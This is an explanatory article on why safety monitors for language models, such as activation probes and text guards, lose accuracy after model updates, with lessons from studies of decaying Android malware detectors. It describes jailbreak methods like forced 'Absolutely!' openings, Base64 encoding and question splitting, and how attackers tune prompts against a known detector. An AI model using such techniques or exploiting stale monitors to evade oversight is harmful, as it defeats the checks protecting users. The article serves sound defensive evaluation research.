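# Why safety detectors validated on old open models may fail on newer ones

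## What is a safety detector, and what can change after it is tested?

A safety detector, also called a monitor, is an automatic classifier that flags attempts to get harmful help from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, so many developers also run a detector alongside the model. Developers test a detector on one model and one collection of prompts, then often keep using it after both the model and the prompts have changed.

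Suppose a company adopts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 2024. Anyone can download the weights of this chat model, the learned numbers that make it up, from the Chinese firm Alibaba. An engineer runs a thousand prompts through the model, half of them harmful, records the numbers that one of its inner layers computes, and trains a small classifier on them to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifier does well on prompts held back for testing. A year later, the company trains the model further on its customers' questions and compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, but leaves the classifier unchanged. The classifier still receives 3,584 numbers for each prompt and returns a score, and no error message appears. The score may or may not still distinguish harmful prompts as well as it did in 2024. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) recreated this situation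 with the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-2-2B-it. Duan trained classifiers on both models, froze the classifiers, and then changed the models in twelve ways.

### Jailbreaks and misuse

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, usually by rewriting a request that the model would refuse. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rewrites by the weakness they exploit. Some make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for instance by ordering it to begin its answer with "Absolutely!". Others put the request into a form that the model learned to read early in training but that its safety training hardly covered, such as Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. More elaborate jailbreaks hide the question by splitting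 it into pieces. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the functions of a computer program each return a word or two of the question, and the prompt asks the model to put them together.

Misuse, the wider term, means using a model to do harm, with or without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the illicit copying of its models. Much of this work looks ordinary in any single message. For example, registering a web domain or configuring a mail server can be a step in a phishing campaign, but system administrators also do both routinely.

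Harmless prompts can also look harmful. "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" contains the word "bomb" but isn't a dangerous request. Zhang and colleagues call such prompts pseudo-malicious, and a detector that flags them will annoy many users who mean no harm.

### What detectors read

A text guard reads the visible text of a conversation, which can be the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. Many text guards are language models themselves. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one trained on about 1.19 million examples. It receives instructions and definitions of the harm categories, followed by the conversation, then rates the latest message as safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category. The "jailbreak" category applies only to prompts, because whether an answer is harmful doesn't depend on the trick that produced it. A guard that reads only the answer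 can miss harm, since a recipe in which food flavourings stand in for chemicals can look innocent. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore use an "exchange classifier", a text guard that checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a language model's internal activations as input. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token (a word or a piece of one). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses a probe that averages the vectors from a chosen layer over the last eight tokens of the prompt, multiplies each entry of the average by a learned weight, and adds up the results.

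Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, which has to compute its activations anyway, while a second language model of similar ability can double the cost of every conversation. Google has added probes to its Gemini models to guard against cyber attacks, and Anthropic expanded its own probe detections after reviewing 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse. Researchers at both companies also combine probes with language-model detectors. In one design from Kramár and colleagues, the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model checks only the prompts with uncertain, mid-range probe scores.

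Some detectors compare incoming prompts with stored examples. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that stores a list of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. A separate network turns each incoming prompt into a vector of 1,024 numbers, placing texts of similar meaning close together. The detector blocks the prompt if its vector is too close to that of any stored prompt. This computation doesn't use the protected model, so the codebook is also a text guard.

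Zhang and colleagues store activations instead. Their detector, MTK, keeps a bank of harmless and malicious examples. At each layer it ranks the whole bank by closeness to the new prompt and averages the places of the nearest harmless examples. If the three closest examples are all harmless, they hold places 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2. If two malicious examples are closer, the nearest harmless ones hold places 3, 4 and 5, and the average rises to 4. The sequence of averages through the layers is the prompt's trajectory, and MTK flags trajectories unlike those of harmless prompts. The idea is that a jailbreak starts among the malicious examples and moves towards the harmless ones in later layers, as the disguise takes effect. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a detector that adds the activations of newly found attacks to its memory while in use, so the detector, too, differs from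 the one its makers tested.

### From a score to a decision

Most detectors produce a number for each prompt, the score, and flag the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a detector gives ten prompts these scores:

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five harmless | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 |
| Five harmful | 0.40, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector catches four of the five harmful prompts. This share, 80%, is its true-positive rate (TPR). It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, perhaps the one about the bomb-shaped cake, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but the detector then also misses the harmful prompt that scored 0.55. The FPR falls to zero and the TPR to 60%.

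AUROC, or AUC for short, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. The ten prompts make 25 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of them. In the other three, the harmful prompt at 0.40 scores below the harmless ones at 0.45 and 0.60, and the harmful prompt at 0.55 scores below the harmless one at 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, adding 0.3 to all ten would leave it at 0.88 but double the false alarms at a threshold of 0.50, so a detector can rank prompts well and still fail in use.

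In practice, an operator first decides what share of false alarms users will tolerate. The operator then scores a set of harmless prompts, the calibration set, and places the threshold so that only that share scores above it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold for a tolerated FPR of α as the 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues use 200 harmless prompts and an α of 5%, so ten prompts may score above the threshold. At 1%, which Tehabsim and colleagues prefer for deployment, only two may, so a few unusual prompts with the highest scores determine the threshold for all later traffic.

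### The detector as a function of the model

Write M for the language model, x for a prompt, and φ(M, x) for the activation vector that M computes for x at a chosen layer. Let h be the probe. The score is then

h(φ(M, x)) = w · φ(M, x) + b,

where w is the list of learned weights and b an offset. Training fixes both. An update replaces M with a new model M′, and from then on the detector computes h(φ(M′, x)). For the same prompt, the score has changed by

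w · (φ(M′, x) − φ(M, x)).

Tsatsos notes that only movement along w affects this expression. The activations can move far in other directions without changing any score, but a modest shift along w can push a prompt across the threshold. So we can't tell from the size of an update alone whether the probe still works.

A text guard depends less directly on M. If it reads only prompts, its score is g(x), which doesn't involve M. If it also reads answers, its score is g(x, M(x)), which depends on M only through the text M generates. That dependence can still matter, because newer models often generate long passages of reasoning before they answer. The Qwen Team collected such passages for its training data because guards increasingly have to classify them.

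Four things can change after the test, and the notation helps to keep them apart.

The prompts change when ordinary users start, for example, to write in other languages, paste in whole documents, or hold fifty-turn conversations when the test set contained only single questions.

The attacks are prompts as well, but their authors choose them with the defence in mind. Persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards, Anthropic reports. In the harshest version of this, which Zhang and colleagues simulate, the attacker knows the detector in full and keeps adjusting the wording until the score drops. (Malware researchers, whose detectors face new programs as well as new attacks, call change over time in the data concept drift.)

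Changing the model from M to M′ is the only one of the four changes that can alter a frozen detector's score for a prompt it has already seen.

The policy, meaning the rules on what counts as harmful, can also change after a detector is tested. The detector still gives a message the same score, but the correct label may be different. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people labelled under some policy, but it doesn't take the policy as an input, so it has to be retrained when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a text guard that takes the written policy as an input along with the content, so an operator can edit the rules directly. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards of this type, tests, among other abilities, how well they adapt to unfamiliar policies, because operators keep revising their rules after a guard is trained.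 The Qwen Team's "controversial" label is a more limited solution that lets strict operators treat those messages as unsafe and lenient ones allow them.

After any of these changes, an operator can keep the detector frozen, with its old weights and threshold. The operator can also recalibrate it, which keeps the weights but sets a new threshold using fresh harmless prompts, or retrain it, which changes the weights. A frozen detector is stale if it has lost accuracy because the model it reads has changed.

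### How one model becomes another

A successor model is any model that derives from an earlier one or replaces it, and there are many routes from M to M′.

Developers usually begin by training a base model, which learns to continue text from a very large body of writing but is not yet good at conversation. They then train it on example dialogues, and often on human ratings of answers, to make an instruction-tuned model, the familiar chat version. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

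Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and takes a lot of memory. LoRA adapters need less. They leave each original weight matrix W unchanged and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 (the size in Duan's experiments) has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The operator can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding BA to W. Both options give the same model, apart from rounding.

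Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. It rounds the weights without training the model further. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The distilled model has the same layer structure as the base and splits text into the same tokens, so a probe built for one can be run on the other without modification.

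A new version is whatever the developer releases next under the same name, which may be the old weights with more training or a model trained from scratch. A model trained from scratch may have activation vectors of a different length (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B), in which case the old probe cannot run. If the lengths match, the probe will still run, but the thousandth entry of the new vector may not correspond to the thousandth entry of the old one.

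A release usually changes more than the model. OpenAI often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A new model also attracts new uses and new attackers. If a detector's accuracy falls in the month after a release, the cause could be the model, the policies, the uses or the attackers. Finding out which requires a test that changes one of these and holds the other three constant.

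## Why did malware detectors that scored 0.99 in papers do worse on later apps?

Malware researchers faced the same mix of causes earlier, and the first fault they found was in their own tests. Papers on detectors for Android malware (harmful apps for phones that run Google's operating system) reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested three published detectors on apps newer than the training data, with harmless and malicious apps in a realistic proportion. Over two years of test apps, the detectors averaged 0.64, 0.58 and 0.32.

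These are F1 scores, which combine two rates. One is the TPR, which malware researchers call recall. The other is precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

F1 is high only if both precision and the true positive rate (TPR) are high. A detector that catches half of the malware and never raises a false alarm has a precision of 1 and a TPR of 0.5, but its F1 is only 0.67.

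### From shuffled apps to dated apps

Pendlebury and colleagues sampled 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public collection at the University of Luxembourg that records dates for its apps. Of these, 116,993 were harmless and 12,735 malicious. The team labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. They counted an app as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and excluded apps with one to three flags. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, so the team set malware's share of the sample at 10% overall and kept it between 8% and 12% in every month.

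DREBIN, the simplest of the three detectors, checks an app's files for a long list of features, such as permissions, system functions and web addresses, and adds up the learned weights of those it finds. It is a linear classifier, like most activation probes. MaMaDroid records which functions in an app call which others and classifies the pattern with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The third detector is a deep neural network that takes DREBIN's features as input.

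Researchers usually tested such detectors by ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffled the apps, cut them into ten parts, trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served once as the test set. Pendlebury and colleagues ran this test on two of the detectors and then changed how the dates of the training and test apps related to each other. The F1 scores were:

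| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Detection of past apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In all four tests, 10% of the apps were malicious, so the proportion of malware can't explain the fall from 0.91 to 0.58 or from 0.83 to 0.32. The amount of training data may explain a little of it, since the last test used one year of apps for training and the random splits used nine-tenths of the apps from three years.

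Most of the errors in the last test were malicious apps that the detectors missed. Over the two test years, DREBIN missed 3,851 and wrongly flagged 965 harmless apps. MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and wrongly flagged 274, and in an average month it caught about 20% of the malware. An operator who judged MaMaDroid by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was working well.

### What a random split leaks

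Cross-validation shuffles apps from different dates, so the detector learns from some apps that are newer than the ones it then classifies. In actual use, a detector deployed in January 2015 could not have learned from a December 2016 app.

This matters so much for malware because malicious programs come in families with shared code or behaviour. If one member of a family is in the training data, a detector will probably recognise its relatives. A random split of three years of apps puts at least one member of almost every family into training, so the test mostly measures how well the detector recognises variants of malware it has learned. Once the detector is in use, however, new families keep appearing. Pendlebury and colleagues consider good results on past malware misleading because past families are likely to have relatives in the training data.

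Another leak occurs when the harmless and malicious apps come from different years, which can easily happen when researchers download them from different sources. Android gains new system functions over time. If all the malware predates a certain function, every app in the dataset that uses it is harmless, so a detector can score well by learning to tell how old an app is. Both detectors in the table scored much higher with this mismatch than when the apps' dates were properly controlled (0.77 against 0.58, and 0.65 against 0.32).

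The effect can also lower a detector's score. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN scored 0.30 with mismatched periods, compared with 0.47 in the properly dated test. A detector that has learned to tell dates apart will do well or badly depending on whether the dates in the test set line up with the classes as they did in training, so its score doesn't measure how well it finds malware.

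### What a malware-heavy test set hides

MaMaDroid's published 0.99 came from a setting in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues imitated this by using 90% malware in both training and testing. With random splits, DREBIN scored 0.98 and MaMaDroid 0.97. After training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the two later years, DREBIN still scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, so the scores showed little of the decay.

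These last scores are poor evidence that the detectors work, because a detector that flags every app would also score high on a test set with 90% malware. It would have a TPR of 1 and a precision of 0.9, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 1.9, or 0.95, slightly above DREBIN's 0.94. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested the same version of DREBIN on a set with 10% malware, it scored 0.45, while flagging every app would score 0.18.

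The ratio of malware to harmless apps in the test set affects F1 by changing precision. If a tester removes harmless apps, the detector still catches the same malware, so its TPR doesn't change. But it has fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake, so its precision and F1 rise.

Developers can, however, choose how much of the training data is malware, and a larger share makes a detector flag apps more readily. Pendlebury and colleagues looked for the best share using only the 2014 apps, with the last four months held back for validation. For MaMaDroid it was 50%. Its average F1 over the two test years rose from 0.32 to 0.53, while false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. Part of its poor performance therefore came from flagging too few apps, which a developer could have corrected without seeing any later apps.

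### Three constraints and a measure of decay

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these findings into three constraints on a test:

- C1, temporal training consistency. Every training app must be older than every test app. In symbols, time(s) < time(t) for every s in the training set and every t in the test set.
- C2, consistent windows for both classes. In each slot of the test period, for example each month, the harmless and the malicious apps must come from the same stretch of time. The training data should follow this rule too, since a detector may otherwise learn to tell dates apart.
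- C3, a realistic class ratio. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in actual use, which for Android they put at about 10%.

C1 was known from earlier work, but C2 and C3 were new. The right ratio for C3 varies by field. Malware is rare among Android apps but makes up the majority of files in some records of desktop downloads. Pendlebury and colleagues expect the constraints to apply in any security field where the examples are dated and the share of attacks is known. Testing a language model's detector, however, requires dates for the model as well as the prompts.

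A detector that passes through a dated test has a score for each month, which makes two detectors awkward to compare. Area Under Time, or AUT, reduces the monthly scores to one number. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Take a detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months. The two neighbouring pairs average 0.8 and 0.6. Their sum is 1.4, and dividing by N − 1 = 2 gives an AUT of 0.70. A perfect detector would have an AUT of 1.

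A detector that scored 0.7 every month would also have an AUT of 0.70, and so would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.9. AUT is an average over the period, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the detector is failing now. Kan and colleagues later added shorter observation windows to show how the score changes within the period.

Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.64 for the deep network, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, which had the highest score in the original papers. DREBIN and the deep network scored about the same on random splits with a realistic share of malware. In the dated test, DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, but the deep network did better overall. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that the network learned more durable combinations of features, while a linear classifier such as DREBIN relies on a few strong features that may go out of date. They didn't test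 this explanation.

On the larger collection, Kan and colleagues found that the deep network led DREBIN over the first 24 months, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.61, but fell slightly behind over 48 months, with 0.49 against 0.50. DREBIN's AUT fell from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth, so most of the loss came early. A two-year test would have favored the wrong detector for four years of use.

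### Two datasets that obey the constraints and disagree

If two teams both follow C1, C2 and C3, they should get similar scores for the same detector over the same years. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) checked this with two respected datasets that obey the constraints, APIGraph and Transcendent. In the years they share, 2014 to 2018, they contain 241,611 and 259,230 apps respectively.

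Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on both datasets, training on each year and testing on the next. Averaged over the four pairs of years, every detector's AUT was 0.16 to 0.20 higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. DREBIN scored 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. Within each dataset, the best and worst detectors were 0.16 to 0.19 apart, so the choice of dataset mattered about as much as the choice of detector. Chow and colleagues traced the difference in scores between the datasets to five decisions that the constraints leave open.

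C1 requires the training apps to be older than the test apps but doesn't define an app's age. Transcendent uses the last-modified date of the app's code file. Attackers can easily change this date, and Android's development tools stopped recording it by default after 2016. Old malware also resurfaces years later with its original date. When Chow and colleagues resampled the Transcendent years from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and in 2025, the later samples contained more 2017 and 2018 malware from families already present in 2014. The contents of a "2014 to 2018" dataset therefore depend on when someone collects it.

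APIGraph instead uses the date on which VirusTotal first received the app. For malware from 2023, these dates lined up with the upload dates in Google's app shop, Google Play, no better than random dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend the upload date itself, because it shows what a detector guarding the shop would have received and when. (Pendlebury and colleagues had used code dates. They checked them for 25,000 apps against VirusTotal's record of when it first saw each file and found no mismatch, but agreement between these two dates doesn't show that either matches the date of publication.)

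A detector's score also depends on which years are used for the split, because some training years are unusually informative and some test years bring little change. On Transcendent, a detector called MalScan had AUTs of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53 in the first three pairs of years and 0.83 in the last. DREBIN beat it in the first three and lost to it in the last, so a researcher who happened to train on 2017 and test on 2018 would have concluded that MalScan was better. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over several successive splits. For DREBIN this gives a mean of 0.72 with a deviation of 0.06, and for MalScan 0.56 with a deviation of 0.16. The ranking in the original TESSERACT study was based on a single split, so it may also depend on the choice of years.

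The choice of app markets has the most dramatic effect. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps were on Google Play, while 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a repository of malicious files. To see what such a mix does, Chow and colleagues built small datasets from Google Play and from other markets. These tests ignore time and isolate the effect of origin. The results for DREBIN were:

| Training data | Test data | F1 |
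|---|---|---|
| Google Play only | Google Play only | 0.776 |
| Google Play only | Other markets only | 0.265 |
| One class from Google Play, the other from other markets | Same arrangement | 0.899 |
| One class from Google Play, the other from other markets | Arrangement reversed | 0.082 |

Judging by the last two rows, the detector almost certainly learned to use an app's origin to classify it. It scored highest when origin indicated class, and its score fell sharply when the origins were swapped between the classes. The other four detectors showed the same pattern.

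Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) had found that DREBIN did this in an earlier experiment, reported in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. DREBIN's TPR fell from 96% to 85%. The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless. Accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless and easy to classify.

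Researchers also have to decide how many antivirus engines on VirusTotal must flag an app before they label it malicious. APIGraph requires 15 and Transcendent 4. Researchers usually exclude apps that have at least one flag but fewer than the threshold, so a high threshold keeps the malware that most antivirus engines already recognise and discards the doubtful cases. Even a threshold of 4 removes more than 56% of the flagged apps in AndroZoo. Arp and colleagues warn against removing uncertain examples from test data, but the TESSERACT dataset excludes them.

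When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of 4, the AUT of HCC, the strongest detector, barely fell over the whole test period, from 0.84 to 0.83. With a threshold of 2, it fell to 0.77, and the drop was steeper in the last 18 months, from 0.84 to 0.68. On Transcendent, neither a threshold of 2 nor one of 15 made a statistically clear difference. The threshold can therefore explain some of the gap between the datasets, but its effect is smaller than the market effect.

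Finally, no reason is given for the size of either dataset. Chow and colleagues tested one detector, DREBIN, on three samples of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. For the first, they used a published method that picks apps uniformly until the sample represents general properties such as file size. This produced about 27,000 apps, only 206 of them malicious, and DREBIN's average AUT was 0.09. Sampling malicious and harmless apps separately gave 42% malware and an AUT of 0.59. When they kept the amount of malware the same and added harmless apps until malware made up 10% of the dataset, it contained 196,450 apps and the AUT was 0.43.

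Researchers rarely make these decisions carefully. Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and found 42 datasets, 40 of which (95%) broke at least three of the five recommendations. Only seven were tested on more than one split in time, and none came with a justification of its size. Chow and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves, and some of them were also on the teams behind the two datasets that did better, Transcendent and the original TESSERACT collection. Still, several of the failings are omissions that a reader can check without accepting all the recommendations.

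### Ten ways to fool oneself

Android malware isn't a special case. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, on subjects from network intrusion to online scams, and looked for ten pitfalls:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the detector will meet |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change later |
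| Data snooping | Training uses information that is unavailable in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The detector learns an accident of the dataset |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings, such as the threshold, on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | No comparison with simpler methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen measure hides errors that matter in use |
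| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | No test under realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | No thought for attacks on the detector itself |

Two reviewers read each of the 30 papers, and a third helped to settle disputes. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. Arp and colleagues contacted the researchers who wrote the papers, and 49 of 135 replied. All 49 agreed that at least one pitfall might affect their work.

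Data snooping covers more than violations of C1. Even when training and test data are correctly split by date, researchers snoop if they choose features or settings by looking at the test set, or if they remove outliers using statistics computed over both sets.

Even a correct result can mislead readers who ignore how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, in a setting with 100 harmless items for every attack. The detector looks excellent from its TPR and FPR alone, but it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches, so more than half of its alarms are wrong.

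### What retraining recovers

The detectors discussed so far were not retrained, but a company can retrain its detector as new malware arrives. Kan and colleagues measured how much this helps over the 48 test months from 2015 to 2018. They retrained DREBIN and the deep network every month, either on all the new apps or on a small share of them. They chose the small share by uncertainty sampling, in which an analyst labels only the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence.

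| New apps labelled each month | Labels over 48 months | DREBIN, AUT | Deep network, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first few labels help most. With 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, both detectors recover nearly half of what full retraining would give them. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, the 1% policy costs 25 days of work over four years and the full policy about 2,500 days, more than the four years contain. (Detectors that abstain when unsure also decay more slowly, but somebody then has to examine the apps they set aside.)

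Even with full monthly retraining, both detectors score below the 0.85 and 0.84 they reached on random splits of the same collection. Each month's test still contains apps newer than anything in the training data, so spending more on labels would not bring the detectors up to their random-split scores.

Some kinds of malware don't require such effort. Kan and colleagues also trained a detector for Windows programs on three months of data and tested it on the next 21, where it had an AUT of 0.80. Its TPR dropped sharply at the start of 2018, but not because of time alone, since the dataset's makers had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 part. A detector for malicious PDF files stayed at 0.97 over ten weeks, which may be too short a period for much to change. Kan and colleagues think that Windows and PDF files change more slowly than phone apps. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports a similar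 result for newer programs, with the F1 of EMBER, a standard Windows detector, falling from 0.948 in mid-2023 to 0.905 in the second half of 2024.

### Decay in newer data

The longest recent measurement for Android comes from Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, who collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because AndroZoo has too few usable apps from that year. They trained several detectors on 2013 and tested them on everything after it. For LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, with features much like DREBIN's, the results were:

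| Test period | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.916 | 0.984 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.403 | 0.823 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.357 | 0.840 |

F1 fell by more than half within about three years and then changed little on average, though individual years varied widely. AUROC fell much less and rose slightly in the last period. The detector still ranked most malicious apps above most harmless ones, but its yes-or-no decisions had become poor.

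The fall in AUROC from 0.984 to 0.823 is better evidence than the F1 scores that the detector itself got worse, because F1, unlike AUROC, changes whenever the share of malware in the test data changes, as the 90% experiment showed. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) describes this problem in another Android dataset. Harmless apps made up 84.9% of the first half of one test set and 32.7% of the second half, so a difference in scores between the halves could come from the mix as well as from the age of the apps. The *McNdroid* classes are also more balanced than those in real use.

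Harmless apps contributed to the change. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's features with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had drifted further than malware, probably because developers had moved to new system functions and tools. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) found that both harmless and malicious examples changed in another field, the detection of web addresses that malware generates to contact its controllers. They trained three kinds of detector on single years of data from 2017 onwards and tested them on every later year up to 2025. As the gap between training and test years widened, the detectors missed more malicious addresses and flagged more harmless ones. About a third of the entries in lists of the million most popular websites change within a year, so a detector would soon face unfamiliar names even without new malware. Detectors trained on 2023 data started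 well but deteriorated within one or two years, so yearly retraining is only a short-lived remedy.

More frequent updates help, but they don't stop the decay in *McNdroid* either. Kamol and colleagues ran a continual-learning method from 2023 that retrains each month on 400 newly labelled apps. It scored 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 from 2018 to 2025. In *Moirae*, Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) trained the same method, there called CL-Malware, on apps from 2011 to 2016. Its accuracy fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on those from 2021. Guessing would give about 50%, because the collection had almost equal numbers of malicious and benign apps.

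The exact size of such a drop deserves little weight. In the same group's *MARD* (2026), CL-Malware reached an accuracy of 71.43% for 2021, ten points higher. Given the findings of *Beyond the TESSERACT*, a different sample of apps could easily produce such a gap. The decline itself is much better established than its size, because it recurs across detectors, datasets and research groups.

Zeng and colleagues also present a detector, *Moirae*, that seems to avoid the decay. It runs each app in a simulated phone and has several language models examine the screenshots, the user's interactions and the system calls. Without any training on malware examples, it classified about 90% of apps from 2021 correctly. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to recognize what an app is meant to do, which changes less than its code. They may be right, but the comparison breaks C1. The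 language models, which include GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M3, are years newer than the test apps, and their training text may well have included descriptions of the malware of 2021. The older detectors were trained on nothing later than 2016.

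## Do tests of jailbreak detectors repeat the malware field's mistakes?

Many tests of jailbreak detectors repeat the malware field's mistakes. Some researchers shuffle their prompts before splitting them into training and test sets, and some test on about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, even though most real users aren't attackers. The language models in these tests are also often two or three years old. Shuffled malware datasets at least contained recent apps, but a test that runs attacks from 2023 on a model from 2023 contains no recent attacks or models.

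### The same few models

Papers on detectors that read activations show the habit most clearly. *JBShield* (2025) presents a detector that looks for two patterns in a model's activations, one typical of harmful requests and one typical of jailbreaks, and flags prompts that produce both. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a classifier on activations compressed into a few numbers per prompt. The table lists the models used in both papers, in Zhang and colleagues' work on MTK (the trajectory detector), and in Tehabsim and colleagues' comparison of several detectors.

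| Paper | Published | Models tested (release date) | Age of the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JBShield* | February 2025 | Llama-2-7B (July 2023), Vicuna-7B and 13B v1.5 (August 2023), Mistral-7B v0.2 (December 2023), Llama-3-8B (April 2024) | 10 months |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | February 2026 | GPT-J-6B (June 2021), GPT-JT-6B (November 2022), Mistral-7B v0.1 (September 2023), Mamba-2.8B (December 2023), Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 19 months |
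| Zhang and colleagues | June 2026 | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B v1.5, Mistral-7B v0.2, Llama-3-8B | 26 months |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | November 2026 | The same four | 31 months |

Vicuna is a chat model that academic researchers made by fine-tuning Llama. By November 2026, Llama-2 was 40 months old. All ten attack methods in Zhang and colleagues' tests are also old, dating from 2023 or 2024.

Old models also limit what a test can include. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but none of the four models in the last two rows does. Llama-2 can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, so a test that uses it can't include a long document or an hour of an agent's work.

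The models in some papers are slightly newer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen and Gemma, and *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) adds three Qwen models to Llama and Vicuna. Google and Anthropic test detectors on their own production models, but outsiders can't repeat those tests.

A handful of papers can't show how common the habit is among detector researchers, but counts from other fields suggest that it is widespread. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) dated the newest model family named in each of 5,775 medical studies. On average, that family was about four months old at publication in early 2023 and eighteen months old by the second quarter of 2026.

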